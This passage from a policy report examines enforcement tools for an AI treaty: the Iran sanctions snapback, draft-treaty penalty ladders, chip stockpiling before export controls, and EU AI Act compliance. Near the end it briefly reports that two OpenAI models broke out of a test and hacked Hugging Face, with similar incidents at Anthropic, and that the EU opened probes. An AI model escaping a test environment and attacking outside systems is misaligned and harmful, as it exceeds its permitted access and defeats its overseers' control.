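- give inspectors full access to its nuclear facilities again
- account for about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, much of which had probably survived the bombing.

Talks in Geneva on 25 August failed, and the Europeans triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran three days later. Iran had agreed to let inspectors back into some facilities, but this was apparently not enough, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. The European offer to delay sanctions remained open during the 30 days that followed. Britain's ambassador called its conditions "fair and realistic" (Al-Monitor, 2025), while Iran's ambassador said the offer was full of unrealistic conditions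 (Geo News, *UK, France and Germany push Iran to accept sanctions delay deal*).

The Europeans' conditions were specific, and inspectors could have checked two of them. But Iran would have received only a delay in return. A few months after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, it would have had to tell inspectors where its uranium was. Those two countries might have used the information to bomb Iran again, and the Europeans could not promise to prevent this because they did not control either country. An AI developer that had to list its hidden data centres in return for more time might have the same fear if its rivals had threatened sabotage.

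On 19 September, four council members voted to continue the relief and nine voted against. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension without the European conditions, and it also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September. The Carnegie Endowment notes that they included an arms embargo and a ban on missile and drone transfers that had already expired.

### Sanctions without inspectors

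Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA almost three months before the snapback, so the snapback did not cause the loss of inspections, but it may have made their return less likely. On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, and Iran abandoned that agreement after the sanctions returned. The agency has since visited some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but none of the bombed ones.

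Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. A memorandum signed in June gave Iran and the United States 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions relief. As this period began, Iran said that inspectors could not visit the bombed sites (Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal. On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister said that talks could resume if Washington was serious (Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).

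The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. The council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the vote and can veto any new measure. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. In November the agency said it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief replied that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites (The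 Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

The sanctions are also difficult to enforce. Russia and China say the sanctions have no legal force because the Western governments had themselves broken the deal (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*). The snapback restored a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Security Council never approved its members. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). The United States is now seeking another multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

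The snapback kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but they could still obstruct each later decision needed to enforce them. An AI treaty with a similar rule should also make the monitoring automatic, for example by choosing the experts and setting aside their budget in advance.

Automatic penalties also need to end in a way the penalized party can believe in. Before September 2025, Iran's relief from UN sanctions continued as long as nobody complained. Now the Security Council would have to pass a new resolution to lift the sanctions, and any permanent member could veto it. A treaty could avoid this by ending the penalty automatically once inspectors certify that the party has met a list of conditions.

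Iran's case alone cannot show that automatic penalties fail. Iran kept to its limits for more than two years while it faced the threat of snapback and was still receiving sanctions relief, and that threat may have helped. By 2025 US sanctions had already cut off much of Iran's trade, so the UN sanctions added less pressure than they would have in 2016.

### Threatened and imposed sanctions

A threat may work before anyone imposes a penalty, and studies that look only at imposed sanctions miss these successes. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, used a database of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 that includes both threats and imposed sanctions. The target made concessions or negotiated a settlement in about 40 per cent of cases. Excluding negotiated settlements, the success rate was 27 per cent.

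They tested whether success depended on the expected cost to the target, its ties to the sender, and how democratic the sender was. They took the expected cost from news reports at the time and rated it minor, major or severe. They measured ties by counting how many alliances separated the two countries, so an ally scored one, an ally's ally two, and so on. Their regressions also adjusted for factors such as whether the dispute concerned security and whether the sender had stuck to earlier sanctions. Missing data reduced the main sample to 556 publicly threatened cases, of which 280 ended without sanctions.

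The cost of the sanctions mattered most. Among the 280 cases that ended at the threat stage, each step up the cost scale multiplied the odds of success by almost six. If a threat of minor sanctions had a 30 per cent chance of success, a similar threat of major sanctions would have about a 72 per cent chance. Higher costs also made imposed sanctions more successful, and Walentek and colleagues found no clear difference between the effect of cost on threats and on imposed sanctions. Senders with a strong record of sticking to their sanctions were also more successful.

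Threats did better than imposed sanctions between allies, and worse between countries with only distant ties. They also did better relative to imposed sanctions when the sender was a democracy. However, neither close ties nor democracy clearly made threats more successful in themselves. Walentek and colleagues suggest that allies understand each other's intentions better, and that democratic leaders suffer politically at home for making empty threats.

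These patterns come from past disputes in which governments chose whom to threaten and when to follow through. Sanctions are usually imposed only after a target has refused to give in, so the targets of imposed sanctions are more stubborn on average. The United States took part in almost half of the cases, and about half concerned trade. Few resemble a demand to stop developing a major military technology.

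Even so, the finding on cost suggests that cutting off advanced chips would be a stronger threat than visa bans. It would have less effect on a country that already made its own chips or could no longer buy foreign ones, because that country would have less to lose. The finding on ties is less encouraging, since the United States and China are not allies and each may misjudge how far the other will go.

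### The penalty ladder in the draft AI treaties

The two MIRI drafts set out almost the same sequence of responses to a suspected violation:

1. A member raises a concern. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the treaty's executive council examines the evidence and can order an inspection.
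3. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or further restrictions on AI work.
4. It can require the violator to give up AI hardware.
5. It can call for sanctions.
6. It can recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

The council does not have to apply the penalties in order, but the drafts treat force as a last resort. Except in an emergency, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

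The early steps suit a party that is late or confused. If a government has miscounted its chips, it can correct the error within days, and extra monitoring would be a small burden. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled the procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues chose five because AI development moves quickly, and they say even five may be too long. In five days, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed could perform about 17 times the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations. The accused government should therefore have to stop the suspicious work while it prepares its answer.

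Surrendering hardware is the most useful of the middle steps because it reduces the violator's ability to continue, whereas sanctions only give it a reason to stop. But this step depends on cooperation. If a government refuses to hand over its chips, the council is left with sanctions or force.

None of the penalties is automatic. The If Anyone Builds It draft has a 15-member council, which includes the five permanent members of the Security Council and makes most decisions by simple majority. Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China on the council and require consensus for an inspection on demand, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A rule like the snapback would help. For example, shipments of new chips to an accused country could stop after 30 days unless the council voted to continue them. The countries that make the chips would still have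 to obey the rule.

### Force as a last resort

Under both drafts, a member can use force without waiting for the council if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. The target may be a member, a state outside the treaty or a private group. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a state that has withdrawn remains a possible target. The attacker must keep its action proportionate, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat is gone. The council reviews the attack and, if it was unjustified, can penalise the attacker.

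Scher and colleagues argue that governments would defend themselves against such a threat whatever a treaty said. If the treaty states this openly, a would-be violator knows what to expect, and the treaty can also limit what an attacker may do. The drafts forbid using an attack to annex territory or change a regime, the kind of assurance Saddam Hussein lacked in 2003. Force may also be the only threat left against a government that believes superintelligence would make it secure and will accept sanctions to get it.

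Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 air strikes on Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. These cases show that states use force against weapons programmes, but they are weak evidence that force restores compliance. Inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years after the 1998 strikes. In Iran, the bombing damaged the enrichment plants, and the IAEA lost track of the uranium. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result, destroying the chips that inspectors knew about while copies of the model survived elsewhere.

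None of those targets had nuclear weapons. The drafts say that members must not treat a justified attack as provocation or retaliate against it, but a government that had already broken the ban on superintelligence would be unlikely to feel bound by that clause. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, or China an American one, the victim might retaliate, and the conflict could become a nuclear war.

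A threat to strike a rival's AI project is credible only if the attacker fears the project more than the nuclear war that a strike could start. Suppose a government thinks the project has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and that a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction. If a strike were certain to stop the project, the government should accept up to a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war. If it put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, it should accept a risk of only up to 2 per cent. If the strike had only a 50 per cent chance of success, both limits would halve.

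Scher and colleagues expect leaders to be willing to act once they understand the danger. But leaders who saw the same danger would also be less likely to start a forbidden project. The threat is needed most when governments disagree about the danger, and a government that thinks the danger is small may not believe that its rival would risk nuclear war to stop the project.

The threat can still be useful. Nuclear powers deterred each other during the Cold War with threats that would have been disastrous to carry out, partly because nobody could be sure the other side was bluffing. A threat of sabotage is also more believable than a threat of bombing, since sabotage kills fewer people and the attacker can deny it. But deniable sabotage would break the drafts' rule that the attacker publish its reasons, and the victim might mistake it for the start of a wider attack.

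## What do chip buyers do before a restriction takes effect?

Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips is among the strongest penalties short of force, but it is much weaker if buyers can stock up first. In the six months before the Netherlands stopped exports of ASML's better chipmaking machines to China at the start of 2024, China imported such equipment at more than twice its earlier rate. Even so, Chinese companies later got most of their capacity to make AI chips from machines that remained legal to buy.

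### The Dutch deadline

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced kind, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), has never gone to China, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019. The next best is the immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, which has water between the lens and the wafer to print finer features. A chipmaker can use it to produce 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. The industry's leaders reached that generation in 2018, and chips of that generation are good enough for AI.

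On 30 June 2023 the Dutch government announced that ASML would need a licence from 1 September to export its better immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. ASML obtained licences to keep shipping some of them to China until 1 January 2024, so buyers had six months from the announcement. The table shows the value of China's imports of all types of Dutch lithography machine.

| Month | Imports | Machines | Average price |
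|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 (monthly average) | $327 million | | |
| July 2023 | $626 million | | |
| October 2023 | $673 million | 21 | $32 million |
| November 2023 | $763 million | 16 | $48 million |
| December 2023 | about $1.1 billion | | |
| January 2024 | $666 million | 20 | $33 million |
| February 2024 | $390 million | 12 | $33 million |

All the figures come from Chinese customs. Shen (2023), in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged*, reported those up to July, and South China Morning Post's *China’s imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November* reported those for the autumn. The 2024 figures are from TrendForce (2024), which also reported that January was 41 per cent below December. The December figure is calculated from that difference.

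As with the American truck buyers, the biggest month was the last before the deadline. The average price also rose in November and fell back in January, which suggests that buyers were getting the more advanced machines while they still could. ASML had expected to sell about $2.4 billion of equipment to China in all of 2023, but imports passed that figure by July. China's share of the company's sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to nearly half in the third, according to Bloomberg's *US pushed ASML to block Chinese sales before deadline*.

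American officials tried to stop the remaining shipments before the restriction took effect. Late in 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the Dutch government about them, and Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly. ASML then cancelled a limited number of deliveries, and the Dutch government partly revoked the licences. Bloomberg could not establish how many machines this affected, but the cancellations cannot have ended the rush, given the December figure.

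The June announcement does not explain the whole surge. A chipmaking machine arrives six to twelve months after it is ordered, according to TechNode's *China’s imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023), so most of the machines that reached China in July must have been ordered before the Dutch announcement. Buyers had earlier warnings, since the United States had imposed its own controls in October 2022 and the Netherlands and Japan had reportedly agreed in January 2023 to follow. China was also building many new chip factories, which would have needed machines anyway.

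### How four months becomes twelve

Stockpiling can delay the effect of a restriction. Suppose a company needs one batch of chips a month, and on 1 January a government announces that sales will stop on 1 May. The company buys three batches a month until then. By 1 May it has bought twelve batches and used four, so it has eight left. These last until the end of December, twelve months after the announcement.

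In general, a company that buys chips at m times its normal rate for T months runs short m × T months after it starts. At three times the normal rate, each extra month of notice postpones the shortage by three months. If the government had given one month's notice instead of four, the company would have run short at the end of March.

The formula assumes that suppliers can triple deliveries, which they often cannot do at short notice. It also assumes that the company's needs stay the same. If those needs doubled on 1 May, the eight spare batches would last only four months.

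Chips and machines also last, unlike fuel, so "eight months of supply" means that a company can keep expanding as planned for another eight months. After that, it stops growing but keeps everything it has. A sales ban therefore limits how much computing capacity a developer can add, but does not prevent the training runs it can already do.

The Dutch figures give a rough estimate of the same kind. China imported lithography machines worth $3.7 billion from July to November 2023, and about $1.1 billion more from the Netherlands in December. At the rate of the first half of the year, it would have spent about $2 billion over those six months. It bought at about 2.4 times its earlier rate and gained almost nine extra months of supply. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because the $3.7 billion includes machines from Japan. But imports in the first half of 2023 were already well above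 those of 2022, and some of that increase was probably stockpiling too.

Imports fell after the deadline to $390 million in February 2024, which was still above the monthly average for early 2023. If buyers had only brought their purchases forward, imports should have slumped, as truck sales did, but Chinese chipmakers had plenty left to buy.

### What the machines can make now

The NXT:1980i, an older immersion model that the 2023 rule did not cover, stayed on sale. In September 2026, Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan, two former US officials at the Center for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimated that Chinese-owned factories had imported 343 immersion machines since 2012. About 270 were NXT:1980is, and only 28 were newer models that the 2023 rule restricted. Some of those 28 may have arrived before the rush began.

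Brown and Khan think that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. In those two years, they bought six times as many of the permitted machines as they have ever owned of the restricted ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026), nobody can reconstruct these numbers from ASML's accounts. If they are right, China bought about 70 per cent of all the immersion machines ASML sold in those years, which is a large share but fits with China's unusually large share of the company's revenue.

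The Netherlands extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1980i on 7 September 2024, but it still approves exports case by case. Purchases barely changed from 2024 to 2025, so the requirement had little visible effect on the number sold. American rules also leave gaps because they bar sales of some advanced tools only to named companies. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe two factories of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers. One is on the American blacklist, and the other can import tools freely because it officially makes older kinds of chip.

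In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute call the period before September 2024 a two-year window for stockpiling. That is partly right. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that the heads of ASML and another equipment maker said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb everything they had bought. Many tools were therefore probably still waiting to be installed. But a company that buys 89 machines' worth of equipment with valid licences in 2025 is not buying ahead of a deadline. Better timing would have kept at most a few dozen advanced machines out of China, whereas a broader rule could have stopped well over a hundred.

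The machines' output is less certain. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026) reports Brown and Khan's estimate that one NXT:1980i in a fully equipped factory could support production of more than 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of China's best AI chips. At that rate, eight machines could have printed all the roughly 800,000 AI chips Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025. China has hundreds of machines, so something other than their number must be limiting production. Many of them make chips for phones, cars and memory, and a large share of the AI chips they print have defects. AI chips also need special memory and packaging, which China is short of.

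Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that China's fleet of lithography machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million pieces of silicon that Huawei wants for its AI chips in 2026. They also put China's current output at only 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the United States and its partners. They attribute this gap to the ban on EUV machines. The Dutch government imposed the ban before ASML had delivered any of these machines to China, so Chinese buyers had none to stockpile.

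### Memory and Nvidia chips

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The United States restricted HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. Press reports had warned of the plan since the summer. The rules took effect immediately, but companies had until 31 December to comply with some of them.

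The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung. Each Ascend 910C chip uses eight stacks, so this would be enough for 1.6 million chips, or two years' production at the 2025 rate. The estimate relies on industry information that outsiders cannot check, and neither Huawei nor Samsung has published a figure. If the stockpile was at least half that size, the memory controls could not have limited Huawei's output until well after they took effect.

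Huawei also used a stockpile of processor wafers made by TSMC in Taiwan for most of the AI chips it shipped in 2025. Huawei was already under sanctions when it obtained some of these wafers, although Fedasiuk and Torres describe them as imports from before the sanctions. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei got thousands of them through other Chinese firms because TSMC did not check carefully who the final customer was. A stockpile may therefore include goods that were never legal to buy, and giving less notice would not have kept those out.

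Orders for Nvidia chips don't reliably show what buyers received. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four large Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth, most of it for delivery in 2024. In October the United States banned those chips with 30 days' notice, then within a week told Nvidia to stop shipping them immediately, so much of the order can't have arrived. DeepSeek, by contrast, built up a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the bans, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), which does not give a number.

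The most reliable figures come from Nvidia's accounts for the quarter in which the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed for China. The government imposed the licence requirement without notice in April 2025. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. If the requirement had taken effect a month later, Nvidia could probably have shipped most of those chips. It is unclear from the accounts how much of the $4.6 billion was stockpiling, because demand for AI chips in China was rising quickly at the time.

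Buyers may act before a government has announced anything. In early November 2026 a scandal over alleged Chinese spying on Nvidia made Chinese companies fear new limits on renting chips abroad. Some contacted data-centre operators to reserve capacity, and smugglers' middlemen began hoarding processors, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The US government issued a rule on remote access four days after that report, so the companies had guessed correctly but had very little time to act.

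### Two rules that were undone

A delay also gives opponents of a rule time to get rid of it. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the computing power companies could export to most countries. Buyers could avoid the caps by accepting security and human rights standards. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May.

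The delay was partly for the next administration's benefit. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the 120-day comment period was meant to give the Trump administration time to consult industry and make changes, according to The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025). Chip companies fiercely opposed the rule. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

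The department did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, when it issued its rule on remote access (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). For eighteen months, companies could ignore the Diffusion Rule even though it had not been rescinded. During that time, Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese developers trained models on rented Nvidia chips in south-east Asia, a practice the rule had been designed to restrict.

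The Diffusion Rule was rescinded before anyone had spent much on complying with it. The delay was not the only cause, since President Trump could also have rescinded a rule that was already in force. But by then exporters would have paid for compliance systems, and some foreign data centres would have accepted the security standards in return for chips. Those companies would have had a reason to defend the rule, or at least less reason to fight it.

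The affiliates rule took effect without delay on 29 September 2025. Until then, companies on the American blacklist could keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later, on 10 November, the Commerce Department suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce. In return, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

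As written, the suspension resembled the snapback in the Iran deal. The restrictions would return automatically on 10 November 2026 "absent a future extension" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In September 2026 the two governments prolonged the truce to 10 January 2027. The department then extended the suspension to the same date, publishing the decision on 9 November, hours before the rule was due to return. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the department gave no substantive reason. The department neither changed the rule nor considered companies' comments.

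The suspension depended on China continuing to export rare earths, which had nothing to do with the rule's purpose. It required nothing of the subsidiaries or their suppliers. Lawyers spent the year urging exporters to use the time to find out who owned their customers, but Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) still addressed companies that had not done so. Those companies had saved a year of compliance costs without penalty. The rule is due back in five weeks, and they may reasonably hope for another postponement.

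The automatic return was weak because the department that set the date could change it without asking anyone. Under the Iran snapback, no single government could have done that. If a single ministry can suspend an AI limit, its government can also trade that limit away, whether it starts at once or after a year.

### Ways to discourage stockpiling

The simplest remedy is to give no notice. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that American export controls are exempt from the usual legal requirements to invite comments and delay a rule's start. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect three days after its release. Within days, bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips that a Singapore company would have rented to ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

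Imposing a rule quickly has drawbacks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the same rule treats chip designers in some friendly countries, notably Israel, as unauthorised until they obtain approval, so some of them faced disruption from the first day. A few weeks of consultation might have avoided that. Surprise also works less well once buyers expect a series of restrictions. American officials have said since 2022 that they will update the chip controls every year, and CSIS thinks that Chinese companies bought early for this reason, even when no new rule had been announced.

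Governments that have to act together find it hardest to avoid giving notice. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools. If Chinese buyers could triple their purchases during those five months, the restriction would not affect their supply until fifteen months after the notice period began. The Dutch government has rejected the bill as an intrusion on its sovereignty, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). An international agreement on AI would take even longer to negotiate, and chip buyers would learn about the talks from the news.

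A purchase cap would help in that situation. Until the restriction took effect, each buyer could buy only slightly more than it used to, for example 1.25 times its average over the past two years. In the example above, the shortage would then come after five months instead of twelve. The average must cover years that are already over, as the ozone treaty's baselines showed. Caps would be fairly easy to apply to lithography machines, since ASML makes nearly all of them and knows its customers. They would be harder to apply to AI chips, because resellers and shell companies can split up an order.

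Another option is to backdate the limit to the day it was announced. Suppose an agreement will let a developer buy 100,000 chips a year, and the developer buys 60,000 extra while the agreement is pending. The regulator could subtract those from the developer's first-year allowance, leaving 40,000. The developer would then gain little by buying early. This works only if the regulator has authority over the buyer and can see what it bought. The Dutch government had no such authority over a Chinese factory that already had its machines.

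Exporters keep some influence over machines they have sold, because the machines need maintenance about every six months, often from ASML itself. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to end this maintenance for machines that can make advanced chips. Ending it would matter more than another ban on sales, since China's two main memory makers reportedly have enough machines for three years of expansion. IO+ reports that without maintenance, the share of usable chips would fall within 12 to 18 months.

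The objections to a servicing ban are serious. Chinese engineers might learn to repair and copy the machines, and Beijing would probably retaliate by restricting raw materials, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief says a full ban would cost the company 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue. A ban would also penalise factories for machines they bought legally, which would give other buyers a reason to replace foreign suppliers before any rule affects them. The memory maker YMTC began doing this in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it.

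Notice periods remain useful for duties that take work. An exporter cannot quickly find out who owns thousands of foreign customers, and the affiliates rule makes it liable even for violations it did not know about. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) treats the year of suspension as time to do these ownership checks properly. But an exporter needs no preparation to stop shipping a particular chip. A government can freeze purchases on the day it announces a limit and still allow months for inventories, ownership checks and inspections. The remote-access rule partly follows this approach, since it restricts new shipments at once and gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence.

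## Do AI companies use extra time to comply?

The European Union gave makers of general-purpose AI models a year to meet new duties before it could fine them. Five months into that year, researchers looked for the training data forms that the law required and found only five, none from a major developer. Companies had a better excuse for being unready for the EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI, because the technical standards for complying were late. Most of the leading laboratories met a voluntary 2025 deadline to publish safety policies, but those policies rarely say when the company would stop developing a model.

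### A year of duties without fines

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start on different dates. The table, based on Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), shows the main dates, including those that an amendment moved in July 2026.

| Duty or power | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
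| Power to investigate and fine their makers | August 2026 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | August 2027 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

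A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its maker must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group. A company that meets these requirements may train a model of any size.

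The training summary is a useful test of how companies spent the year, because anyone can check whether they have published one. The Commission released the six-page form only nine days before the duty began, which is a fair excuse for not publishing in the first few months. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for completed forms up to 12 January 2026 and found none from the major providers, although many of these had released updated models. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their data, while the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had published detailed forms.

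In March 2026 an official at the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). If companies had lacked staff or expertise, the small ones should have had the most trouble. The large ones had more to lose from disclosure. A detailed list of training data sources helps copyright holders decide whom to sue, and several developers were already in court over their training data. The Commission was also still considering which newer models had to comply immediately, so a company could hope that its latest release would count as an update of an old one.

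Because there was no penalty until August 2026, a company that waited to comply lost little except goodwill. It might even have gained by seeing what its competitors disclosed before deciding what to disclose itself.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision during the grace year as "very cooperative". On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that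 had not published training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

Some of those 30 companies may not have been late, because a company that has released no new model since August 2025 has until August 2027. The figure and the January search counted different things, so comparing them can't show whether companies rushed to comply before the fines began. Still, the figure shows that many providers reached the end of the year without publishing the form or talking to the regulator. If they ignore the formal request or answer it misleadingly, the Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

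The office also has to deal with incidents more serious than missing forms. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Anthropic disclosed similar incidents.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the companies had answered the first requests and did report incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told reporters in Lisbon that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions,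 including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. As of 4 December, it had only asked questions. This pace is fairly quick for a new regulator opening a complicated case, but slow relative to the nine-month timetable Wiblin proposes for limiting recursive self-improvement.

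It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model still in development. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the office would not apply the rules during testing but would do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The companies may well challenge this in court. Even if the Commission wins, it will be poorly placed to enforce a limit on training if it can act only after a model escapes.

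Outsiders have urged the office to act soon. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, as saying that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The six months end in early February. The Commission also has to consider President Trump, who accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. The threat of a fine will have less effect if AI companies expect Washington to protect them.

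### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The high-risk rules cover uses of AI in which a mistake can lose somebody a job or a loan, or harm their health. Companies that sell such systems have to manage the systems' risks, document how they work and make sure people can oversee them. Because the rules do not limit how capable a model may become, they are better evidence of how companies and regulators treat a deadline than of whether a laboratory would stop building a model.

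In July 2025, a year before most of these rules were due to apply, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop". The companies included ASML, Philips, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Euronews (2025). They wanted more time to comply and time for the EU to simplify the rules. The Polish government, which had chaired meetings of EU ministers until June, had already suggested a pause.

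The European Commission at first refused to delay the AI Act. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to Anticoruptie.md's *The Wrong Pause* (2025). Privacy, consumer and children's rights groups wanted it to keep that position, and argued in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.

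Four months later, the Commission itself proposed a delay. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (TechTarget, *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, 2026). A company that believed the spokesman and prepared for August 2026 was ready 16 months earlier than necessary, while one that expected a delay avoided the expense of preparing early.

The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the official reasons for the delay. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that turn the Act's broad requirements into specific steps, and governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. 高 reports that member states should have named a single contact point for supervision by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission that they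 had done so.

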